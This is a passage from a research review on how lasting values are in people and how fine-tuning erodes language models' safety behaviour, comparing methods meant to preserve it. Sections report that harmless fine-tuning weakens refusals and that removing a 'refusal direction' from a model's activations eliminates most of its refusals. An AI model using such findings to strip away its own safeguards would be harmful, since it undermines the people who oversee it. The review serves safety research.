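Still, people with amnesia can learn skills, as H.M. did, and can come to associate a new person with good or bad experiences without remembering the meetings. A woman known as H.C. was probably short of oxygen when she was a week old, and her hippocampus is much smaller than normal. She remembers events very poorly, but she had finished high school and a year of college and was engaged when Davidson and colleagues studied her. Someone like H.C. would be a better test, because she has learned a great deal since the damage. But Davidson and colleagues measured her social life, not her values, and she still has some hippocampal tissue.

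In the dilemma experiment, the five men's hippocampi were only about 12% to 17% smaller than those of the healthy men, so the remaining tissue could also have supported some replay. The groups in these studies are tiny, and no study measured a patient's values both before the damage and years later, as a real test of lasting values would require.

### Everyday life as interleaved practice

A value may last without special protection in the brain if a person keeps using it. Someone who retrains as an accountant spends the day on tax rules, but also has to decide whether to admit a mistake, keep a promise or help a colleague. These decisions mix practice of old values with new material, as in interleaved learning, so the hippocampus doesn't have to store the old material in the meantime.

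The practice can be infrequent. If only one in ten of the two-weight network's training examples comes from task A and the others come from task B, training takes longer but still ends at (0, 1), which solves both tasks. The rest of the training can be about something else, as long as one set of weights can do both.

New experience can also contradict what was learned earlier. Suppose that A's input, (1, 1), should still produce 1 in one example out of ten, but should produce 0 in the other nine. No weights can satisfy both, so the output settles at 0.1. By analogy, the content of new learning should matter more to a person's values than the amount. Learning accountancy should do little harm to a person's honesty, but working in a firm that rewards cheating might do a lot.

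Lake and colleagues argue that people may strengthen a value each time they act on it. In line with this, an earlier study by Lake and others found that the value people placed on tradition predicted their behaviour much better when tradition was very important to them (a correlation of 0.63) than when it was unimportant (0.22). If important values get more practice, that could explain why they are also more stable. But the Australian surveys didn't test whether practice causes the stability. People may instead act most consistently on the values that were firmest to begin with.

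Other people also give us practice in our values, by approving of some conduct and objecting to the rest. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe a theory of personality in which people commit to roles, such as parent or employee, and the demands of those roles shape their values. People also choose surroundings that suit them, as the police recruits did. Under this theory, values should change when surroundings change. The Polish migrants to Britain showed clearer change than the recruits, but migrants also have a lot to learn, so we can't tell whether their values changed because they lost familiar practice or because new experience interfered.

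The same explanation could apply to the amnesic patients. K.C.'s family would have kept expecting him to be polite every day, whether or not he remembered the day before.

### Emotion, habit and coherence

Values may also last because they rest on emotional and reward systems that ordinary learning changes little. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region involved in emotion, can alter moral judgment and conduct. This is direct evidence that values rest partly on emotional systems, but it doesn't show that those systems resist learning. Amnesic patients can learn who is pleasant and who is not, which suggests that emotional responses can change even without much help from the hippocampus.

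Emotions can also outlast memories. McCormick and colleagues' review describes people with hippocampal damage who watched sad or happy film clips and still felt the emotion long after they had forgotten the film. This could help a value last after a person forgets the experiences behind it, although the effect was on a passing mood and a value has to last for years.

Genes may help keep values stable by steadily pushing a person towards the same preferences. Lake and colleagues note that values and personality traits are heritable to a similar degree. But heritability describes why people differ from one another, so it doesn't by itself explain why one person's values stay the same.

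Habit may also keep values in place. Many people with amnesia keep excellent manners. A patient who thanks the nurse may still care about courtesy or may be following a routine that no longer depends on caring. The studies of amnesia didn't try to distinguish the two. Researchers could do so by putting patients in unfamiliar situations where the usual polite phrase would hurt someone, and seeing whether they abandon it.

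The way values fit together may matter too. In Schwartz's theory, values that share a goal tend to rise and fall together, while opposing ones, such as power and universalism, tend to move in opposite directions. *Value incoherence precedes value change* combined 13 samples of children and adolescents from seven cultures, 7,126 participants in total. Those whose values fitted this structure less well at the start changed more afterwards. The result resembles McClelland's finding that a network can learn facts consistent with what it already knows with little disturbance, but careless answers could also produce it. A child who ticks boxes at random will seem to have incoherent values in the first survey and different ones in the next.

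## How readily does further training change a language model's dispositions?

Researchers choose a language model's training data, count the examples and give the model the same test before and after training. The panel studies of human values couldn't record how much each person had learned between surveys.

Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that training on even popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, made safety-trained models less safe (recounted in Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Helpfulness Hurts*, 2026). The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics problems reduced safety far more than training on film reviews.

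### A trained concern for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to give models compassion towards animals, which ordinary safety training largely ignores. They trained a model on 3,000 artificial documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. It then scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, while a model trained on example instructions and answers scored 40%. This advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions.

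Seawell and colleagues tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 such documents and trained copies of it further on either general helpfulness data or programming exercises. The test questions involve animal welfare but don't ask about it directly. In one, a farmer wants help managing several hundred wild horses and is considering a cull. The model trained on helpfulness data explained permits and costs, and scored zero. The model trained on code also suggested a cull, but it discussed the ethical problems and described fertility control, and got full marks.

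| Training after the compassion documents | Examples | Compassion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.2% |
| Supervised, helpfulness data | 5,000 | 35.7% |
| Supervised, coding data | 5,000 | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness data | 1,500 | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, coding data | 1,500 | 30.3% |

(An earlier version of the paper gave 18.7% and 32.0% for reinforcement learning, using a different average. In the current version, the summary table and the text disagree about whether these two scores cover only the English questions.)

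The small rise after supervised coding could have been due to chance. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data does more damage than code because the model uses the same internal representations for it as for moral advice, and mostly separate ones for code. They didn't measure this overlap, but the explanation would fit Holton and colleagues' ring experiment, in which learning a new rule similar to the old one did more damage than learning a very different one.

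The quality of the data may also explain part of the result. On the test's control questions, the model's score fell from 56% to 22% after supervised training on the helpfulness data, which contains many errors, and rose to 78% after training on code. Some of the lost compassion may therefore reflect a general decline in answer quality. The study also didn't include a third subject, such as mathematics, so it is unclear whether helpfulness data is unusually harmful or code is unusually harmless.

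Seawell and colleagues also report damage to moral reasoning in general, but that result looks unreliable. In one evaluation with 67 English questions, the coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points. In another, with 67 English questions from the same test, the gap was 2.8 points and not significant. The difference in compassion is better supported because it also appeared on questions in other languages, even though all the later training was in English.

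### Why the order of training matters

Developers usually train a model to behave safely before customers fine-tune it for their own purposes. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether this order puts safety at a disadvantage. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on pairs of tasks, one for safety and one for capability, in both orders, with 2,261 examples of each task. The capability tasks were answering science or common-sense questions. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements about social groups, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well when someone objects to an offensive remark.

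In all nine pairings, training on the second task reduced performance on the first task more when the first task was the safety task. On average, safety performance fell by about 18 percentage points after capability training, while capability performance fell by about 4 points after safety training. In one pairing, accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by 43 points after the model learned to answer science questions, but accuracy on the science questions fell by only 1 point when the order was reversed.

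The losses were also uneven, which a developer who checked only the average would miss. When the model was trained on toxic statements and then on yes-or-no common-sense questions, its accuracy fell 10 points more on statements about Muslims than overall.

One possible reason for the order effect is that the loss curved more sharply on two of the three safety tasks, which makes a task easier to damage. The format of the questions may matter too. After the yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy at labelling statements toxic or not toxic was 53%, close to guessing. In both tasks with large drops, the model chose from fixed answers. The third task, in which the model wrote its own replies, never dropped more than 4.4 points, and it is the closest of the three to a disposition. The experiment shows that safety-related skills are easy to lose, but it is weaker evidence about how a model behaves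 in conversation.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked language models' opinions through the stages of post-training. They asked four pretrained models, with three to eight billion weights, 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each reply as support, neutral or oppose. These stances on particular issues are narrower than values in Schwartz's sense.

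Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances early and strongly, even though developers had built the data mainly to teach models to follow instructions. Training a Llama 3 model with three billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on the artificial Alpaca data instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models learned these leanings from their data, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

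The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that, with standard data, it hardly changes the stances set by supervised training. This slightly overstates their result, because the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another. Most shifts were smaller, probably because the better and worse answers in standard data tend to differ in style rather than opinion.

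To test this explanation, the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training with direct preference optimization raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers were supportive. Proximal policy optimization still produced almost no change, because it penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Whether later training changes a disposition therefore depends on which answers its data favour and how far its method lets the model move.

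### Learning from the model's own answers

Two training methods can teach a model the same task but differ greatly in how much of its earlier ability they preserve. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on other abilities, such as common sense and coding. The models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task, and their other scores hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, the other scores fell as the model improved, and when the new task was mathematics, they fell sharply even for small gains.

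To explain the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives an answer *y* the probability π₀(*y*), and the fine-tuned model gives it π(*y*), the divergence is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(*y*) · ln[π₀(*y*) / π(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. They average this over questions from the new task. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it becomes large if answers that the original model often gave become rare.

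Suppose a mathematics problem has two acceptable answers, "1/2" and "0.5", and the original model writes the fraction 90% of the time. Someone fine-tunes it on solutions by a teacher who uses each form half the time. If the model copies the teacher exactly, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

If the teacher writes the decimal 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.76. The model was right every time before the training, so the change did not improve its accuracy.

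Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers rewards both forms equally, so it doesn't push the model away from writing the fraction 90% of the time, and the divergence can stay near zero. Training on answers the current model has just produced is called on-policy learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognize clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. The divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. In the language models, the figure was 71%. The size of the changes to the small network's weights predicted forgetting much less well. It accounted for only 58% of the variation even when weighted by the Fisher information, the measure of importance used in elastic weight consolidation.

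They also worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its original behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so closeness seems to matter more than the choice of method. Their proof that reinforcement learning finds the closest solution is less general, because it assumes a simplified set of possible policies. It also concerns the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which is 0.51 instead of 0.37 in the first example.

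Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. Supervised training on general-knowledge questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the questions by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. The other tasks included two safety tests, but the average combines them with tests of ability, so it doesn't show how much safety alone declined.

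Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy learning is the main cause, but found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, so in a linear model divergence would account for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In one comparison, the model that had moved further from the original forgot less.

Training a model on its own answers isn't always enough to prevent forgetting. In one experiment, a model was trained on correct answers it had given before the training began. It forgot a great deal, though in theory this method should have kept it very close to its old behaviour. One possible reason is that repeated training on a fixed set of answers makes the model too confident in them. Collecting new answers before each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

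In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, a model trained on science questions with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the attention heads in its original circuit, compared with 52% for the supervised model. It also forgot less, although it diverged more from the original model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because the researchers measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Nor was this a direct comparison of the two methods, since the reinforcement learning was applied to a model that had already gone through supervised training. The result still suggests that a model's answers can change a good deal while much of the circuitry behind its old abilities stays in place.

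The compassion results are stronger evidence against the hope that reinforcement learning will protect dispositions. Reinforcement learning damaged compassion more than supervised training did, with less than a third as many examples. The difference in rewards probably explains this. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded answers only for being correct, but Seawell and colleagues scored answers with models trained on human preferences, which may give lower scores to answers that raise animal welfare when nobody asked.

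Even a small difference in reward can greatly change how often a model shows a disposition. Chen and colleagues give the standard result for reinforcement learning with a penalty on divergence from the original model. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model mentions the horses' welfare in 60% of its answers, and those answers earn 0.2 less than the others. With β = 0.1, the value Seawell and colleagues used, the share would fall to about 17%. So on-policy learning can preserve a disposition that doesn't affect the reward, but it can also remove one that lowers it.

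### Erased or hidden?

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan suggested in 2024 that forgotten behaviour might only be hidden. They proposed that a language model infers from each prompt which of its many tasks to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. On this view, a model trained on mathematics might treat a harmful request as a problem to solve. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the work, a carefully chosen prompt can bring back the old behaviour.

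Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, devised a test that distinguishes hidden knowledge from lost knowledge. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays, universities and employers. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and later about another 20,000 invented people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

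The researchers then retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Even after the last stage of training, this restored its accuracy to 96%. The retraining could not have taught the model the birthdays of people who were left out, so the model had kept almost all the facts but lost the ability to use them in its answers. Kim and Choi found something similar when they looked inside models that had stopped naming old categories correctly.

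This test is harder to apply to a disposition. If a model refuses a wide range of harmful requests after retraining on ten refusals, it may have recovered its old tendency or learned a new one. To tell which, researchers could give the same ten examples to a copy that had never had safety training. If the previously trained model learned to refuse much faster than the copy, some of the old disposition must have survived. This is Ebbinghaus's measure of savings, which researchers also used to find what the Korean adoptees had kept of their first language.

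A hidden disposition is no more useful to someone using the model than an erased one, but a developer may be able to restore the hidden one with very little training.

### Is the loss of safety ordinary forgetting?

In 2026 an independent researcher argued that safety training erodes like everything else a network learns. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as ordinary skills, so training on new data can damage either. This would explain why even harmless data can erode safety training.

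As in the two-weight network, the curvature of the old loss can cause forgetting that the gradients don't reveal. For harmless data, the gradients of the new task and of the safety training can be almost perpendicular, with a cosine near zero. This suggests little conflict, but it isn't decisive evidence against the argument. A better test would measure how much of the update falls in the directions where the safety loss curves most sharply, as Peng and colleagues did for image networks.

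The researcher also trained a tiny language-model-style network on an ordinary task and a simple refusal rule, then on an unrelated task. In three runs, performance on the ordinary task dropped below 90% within 20 steps, while the refusals lasted for 210, 300 and 2,000 steps. The network's internal tendency to refuse weakened steadily in all three runs, well before the refusals stopped. If larger models behave the same way, a model could be close to failing its safety tests while still passing them.

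That assumption is very uncertain, since the network was very small and had a refusal rule built for the experiment. Some of the results also fit the argument poorly. The refusals outlasted the ordinary skill, whereas safety skills were easier to lose in Ung and colleagues' experiments. A control task with an entirely different vocabulary damaged the ordinary skill just as quickly, although one would expect it to interfere less. The experiment shows that unrelated training can wear away a refusal rule, but not that this happens through the same mechanism that makes large models forget facts and skills.

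The argument is still plausible for harmless data that have little to do with safety, but it is weaker when the new data train the model in an opposing habit. In a collection of helpful answers, almost every example shows someone asking for something and getting it. A model could learn from these examples to do whatever people ask, and so refuse less without having forgotten anything in the usual sense.

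### Losing one disposition and gaining another

Training can give a model a new disposition that extends far beyond the examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents were about animals, but they also made the model more compassionate towards people. In the same way, Alpaca's examples of following instructions made models more likely to take a supportive stance on immigration. (Deliberately harmful data can both weaken a model's safety training and teach it bad behaviour that spreads to unrelated subjects.)

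Comparing the model with its starting point can help separate the two processes. If training only erases a disposition, the model should return, at most, to how it behaved before it acquired that disposition. If it goes further, it has learned something new. Making this comparison for the compassion experiment would require the score of Llama 3.1 8B before it was trained on the documents about animals. Seawell and colleagues start their comparison after that training, so we can't tell whether a score of 15.4% is a return to the model's earlier behaviour or a new disposition to leave animals out.

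If new training only disturbs an old disposition, keeping that disposition in the weights may be enough to protect it. If the training teaches a conflicting disposition, the model has to learn when each should apply, or the developer has to decide which should take priority.

### Do the results apply to the largest models?

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models with three billion weights, Chen and colleagues tested models with between one and eight billion, and the studies of compassion, task order and political stances used models with at most eight billion. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the link between divergence and forgetting holds in the largest models.

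Bhatia and colleagues point to later work that found the same pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models. Researchers applied supervised fine-tuning alone to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on a range of safety tests. These dispositions therefore seem to come mostly from supervised training in a leading model, as in a small one.

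This doesn't show that a customer's harmless data would undo that work. A large model might have enough capacity to learn mathematics or tax law without disturbing its refusals, as Chan's argument about interference suggests. But one stage of supervised training can evidently give a large model most of its safety behaviour, so another stage might take some of it away. Imanov's report on forgetting in larger models doesn't settle the matter, because it covers skills rather than dispositions and its numbers are unreliable. The most useful experiment would be to fine-tune a current leading model on several kinds of harmless data and measure how often it complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones, before and after.

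## Can replay and regularization keep a language model's dispositions in place?

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can try to keep the models safe by changing how it trains them. Most of the available methods were first developed to teach image networks one group of pictures after another. Some work very well when a language model has to learn a single new task and keep refusing harmful requests, but the results look worse when researchers also count the harmless requests it refuses.

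### How the methods work

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dark experience replay (DER), which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, stores some old inputs together with the logits that the network produced for them. For a safety-trained model, the loss becomes

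L_user + λ · average of ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖².

L_user is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, *x* is a stored example, *z* holds the safety-trained model's logits for it, and *f*(*x*) holds the current model's logits. The number λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. The "dark" in Dark Experience Replay refers to "dark knowledge", the information in a network's scores for the answers it didn't choose. For example, the logits for a picture of a 2 also record that it looks a little like a 3, which the label leaves out. A variant called DER++ also trains the network on the stored labels.

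Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no old examples. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, ran the old network on the new task's photographs, recorded its answers, and trained the network to keep giving them while it learned the new task. This is distillation, with the network's earlier version as the teacher. In the version for language models, the loss is

L_user + β · average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*_safe(*x*)‖²,

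where *h*(*x*) is the model's internal activity just before the output layer, *h*_safe(*x*) is the same for the safety-trained model, and *x* now comes from the customer's data. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new inputs may be a poor sample of the old task. A model that learns mathematics this way keeps its old internal response to mathematics problems, and the developer has to hope that this also preserves its response to requests for help with a crime.

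A-GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, stores old examples but doesn't train on them directly. As Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) describe in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, each step calculates a gradient *g* on the new data and another, *g*_old, on a random batch of stored examples. If the two conflict, meaning that *g* · *g*_old is negative, the method replaces *g* with

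*g* − [(*g* · *g*_old) / (*g*_old · *g*_old)] *g*_old.

A-GEM removes the part of each training step that would raise the average loss on the stored examples. An older version, GEM, applied a separate constraint for each earlier task. A-GEM is much faster, but one old task can get worse while the others improve.

The two-weight network shows how DER and LwF differ. It has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1) in task A, and must now learn to output 0 for (1, 0) in task B. DER would store (1, 1) with the output 1, so its penalty is zero for any weights that solve A. LwF uses only B's input, for which the old network's output was 0.5. Matching that output pulls *w*₁ back towards 0.5 but doesn't constrain *w*₂.

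A-GEM doesn't alter the first step, because A's gradient is still zero, so A's output falls to 0.95. It adjusts each later step so that *w*₂ rises by as much as *w*₁ falls, which prevents further damage but never repairs the first drop.

| Method | What it has to store | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | The old weights and an importance value for each | 0.75 | 0.25 |
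| LwF | The old network, or its responses to the new inputs | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| DER | Old examples and the old network's logits for them | 1 | 0 |
| A-GEM | Old examples with their correct answers | 0.95 | 0 |

(The figures for elastic weight consolidation, EWC, and for LwF give the penalty the same weight as the new task.)

### One new task

Alssum and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples before training it on any of the customer's data. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sound dangerous, with helpful answers. During the later fine-tuning, DER and A-GEM could use a sample of these examples equal in size to 5% of the customer's data, which was 250 examples for mathematics.

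| Method | Mathematics: harmful compliance | Mathematics: score | Film reviews: harmful compliance | Film reviews: score | Code: harmful compliance | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
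| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

DER almost eliminated the loss of safety, but the model answered 14 fewer questions correctly on a test of 500 mathematics problems. A-GEM preserved safety nearly as well, with an even smaller drop in correct answers.

EWC's penalty was too weak to protect the refusals from mathematics training, yet it stopped the model from learning much about programming, where the score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. A stronger penalty might have saved more refusals but would presumably have lowered the programming score further, the same trade-off as in the two-weight network. Buzzega and colleagues also found a wide gap between replay and weight penalties in networks trained on images. They suggest that importance values calculated on an early task become unreliable as the network changes.

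LwF's results may contain a copying error. In another experiment, Alssum and colleagues made one in ten of the customer's examples a harmful request with a harmful answer. Harmful compliance rose for ordinary fine-tuning, DER and A-GEM, but LwF's rates were exactly the same as before (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%), as were two of its three task scores. One set of results may have been copied into the wrong table. When the researchers raised the harmful share to one in five, LwF's rate after mathematics training jumped to 55.6%. If the figures for one in ten are right, LwF works almost perfectly at that share but fails abruptly by one in five.

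Of the two replay methods, DER worked better on the mixed data. After mathematics training with one harmful example in ten, the harmful-compliance rate was 2.3% with DER and 16.6% with A-GEM. A-GEM only limits how the new data can change the model, while DER keeps training the model toward its old answers. Even with three harmful examples in ten, the rate with DER was 4.8%.

Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only with the mixed data. After mathematics training, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests with DER, 3.0% with LwF and 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that the extra safety examples made the model more sensitive to anything that looks harmful. They don't report the rate before fine-tuning, so DER may only have preserved a rate that was already about 14%.

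### Preserving old behaviour or teaching new behaviour

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated these possibilities by comparing each trained model with its original version. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to complete computer code, summarize German news and answer science questions, one task after another, in all six possible orders. Each task had 5,000 examples.

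Ordinary fine-tuning made both models less safe in every task order. On average, harmful compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Task order made a large difference, which a developer who tested each task separately would have missed. Llama's rate rose only to 10.4% after the science questions when they came first, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of training when they came last.

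The researchers then added 500 stored examples to each task's data. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The loss was

L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_logits.

L_answers trains the model to produce the stored answers, as in ordinary replay. L_logits trains it to match the original model's logits on the same examples, as in DER. The researchers set α and β to 0 or 1 to test each part alone and both together. The table averages results over three of the six orders, so its figures for ordinary fine-tuning differ slightly from those above.

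| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replayed answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation (DER) | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both (DER++) | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

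Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still fulfilled almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of a set of harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous. Ordinary fine-tuning had nearly eliminated Llama's refusals of these harmless requests, but it had also made the model less safe.

Replaying chosen answers taught Mistral a new disposition instead of preserving its old one. The model had fulfilled 52.1% of the harmful requests before any of this training, and it fulfilled 1.0% afterwards. The stored examples didn't correct its mistakes, because the researchers had selected harmful requests that the original model already refused. Training on those refusals made Mistral also refuse harmful requests that it used to fulfil, and many harmless ones.

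This also explains why DER left harmful compliance at 0.5% in Alssum and colleagues' study and 46.7% in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's. Distillation can only be as good as the model it copies. Alssum and colleagues' teacher had just been through extensive safety training, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used Mistral as its makers had released it.

Measurements of the models' internal activity partly support the distinction between preserving and teaching. Researchers can find a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from Llama after distillation eliminated 71% of refusals, about the same as in the original model. After training on replayed answers, removing it eliminated only 6%, so the refusals seemed to depend on something else. The difference was much smaller in Mistral. Ruellan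 and Benavides-Prado caution that they looked at only one layer, and that another direction might account for Llama's remaining refusals.

The mixture of stored examples affects over-refusal. For two of the orders, the researchers gave Mistral equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and used both parts of the loss. Over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order, while harmful compliance rose by 5.5 points. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, and harmful compliance rose by 1.2 points. This is a better trade-off, but the model still refused far more harmless requests than the original did.

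Tests of the new tasks would not have revealed any of this. Mistral scored between 53 and 54 on code completion with every method, whether it refused 4% or 66% of the difficult harmless requests.

Methods other than replay can also increase over-refusal. SafeLoRA adjusts the weight changes after training to align them with earlier safety training. It reduced Llama's harmful compliance from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%.

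### When the safety examples are missing

A company that downloads an open model usually can't replay the model's safety training data, because few developers release them. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) instead uses a form of generative replay, in which the model writes its own safety-related requests and answers them. The researchers filter out repetitive, garbled and irrelevant requests, then use a second model to find unsafe answers, which they replace with safe ones. The resulting examples make up a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

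They tested this on four models and five harmless tasks. The method cut Llama 3's average share of unsafe replies after fine-tuning from 6.3% to 0.6%, and Mistral's from 45.5% to 13.7%. Only OLMo 2's training data was public, and for that model the artificial examples worked about as well as the original ones (0.5% unsafe replies against 0.6%).

Replay protects a disposition only if the replayed examples show it. Mixing in examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, sometimes made a model less safe than mixing in none. With Llama 3, it raised the share of unsafe responses from 6.3% to 31.6%.

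The method lowered some models' accuracy, mostly by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's score on a test of what pronouns refer to dropped from 82.4% to 73.1%. The replacement of "unsafe" answers is a more serious concern. Fang and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would call that request harmless, and training the model to refuse it could teach it to refuse other harmless requests. Their two main measures, task accuracy and unsafe replies, would not detect this.

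Choosing the customer's data more carefully may also make safety examples unnecessary. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that the training examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and pushed models back towards their pretrained behaviour. Leaving those examples out better preserved refusals, truthfulness and common-sense reasoning over several tasks, and the models still learned the tasks competitively. But large gradients tend to come from examples that contradict what the model already does, so the method might discard the examples the model would learn most from.

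### Learning several dispositions in turn

The studies so far aim to protect safety while a model learns skills. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B six sets of preferences one after another, including following instructions, being helpful, avoiding harm and giving truthful answers. Each example paired a preferred answer with a rejected one.

LifeAlign combines replay with two further steps. It keeps a sample of each task's examples and mixes them into later training, but gives less weight to those the model already gets right. The usual loss is −log σ, where σ is the probability that the model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. LifeAlign multiplies this loss by (1 − σ)². The multiplier is 0.25 when the model is equally likely to rank either answer first (σ = 0.5), and only 0.01 when it is very likely to rank the preferred answer first (σ = 0.9).

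The other step is named after memory consolidation. After each task, the method treats the change in the weights as a short-term memory. It removes the weakest components as noise, then halves whatever part of the change lies along the same directions as changes from earlier tasks. If an earlier task had changed two weights by (1, 0) and the new one called for (0.6, 0.8), the method would add (0.3, 0.8). It halves the overlapping part whether the new change opposes the earlier one or agrees with it. In the example, both tasks raise the first weight, but the method still halves the new increase.

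| Method | Average score after all six tasks | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six tasks trained together | 57.0 | – |

Another language model judged the answers and assigned the scores reported here. The consolidation step contributed most to preventing forgetting. Without it, scores on earlier tasks fell by 4.5 points, but they barely fell without the change to the loss. The method also avoided forgetting when the tasks came in reverse order, and scores on earlier tasks rose by 0.5 points.

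Still, this test is easier than it sounds, because two of the six tasks reward harmless answers and the later one can refresh what the earlier one taught. The other measures compare the wording of an answer with a reference text. None of these measures shows how often the model would fulfil a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Li and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a model can keep several styles of answering, but weaker evidence about how it responds to dangerous requests.

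### Protecting a model in advance

All these methods work only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses them, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it in the ordinary way. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) try to make the model itself more robust during its safety training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the model with the highest average reward. Their method looks for a model whose reward would stay high even after the most damaging change of limited size:

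maximize over π the minimum over *Q* of the average reward of *Q*, where KL(*Q* ‖ π) ≤ ρ.

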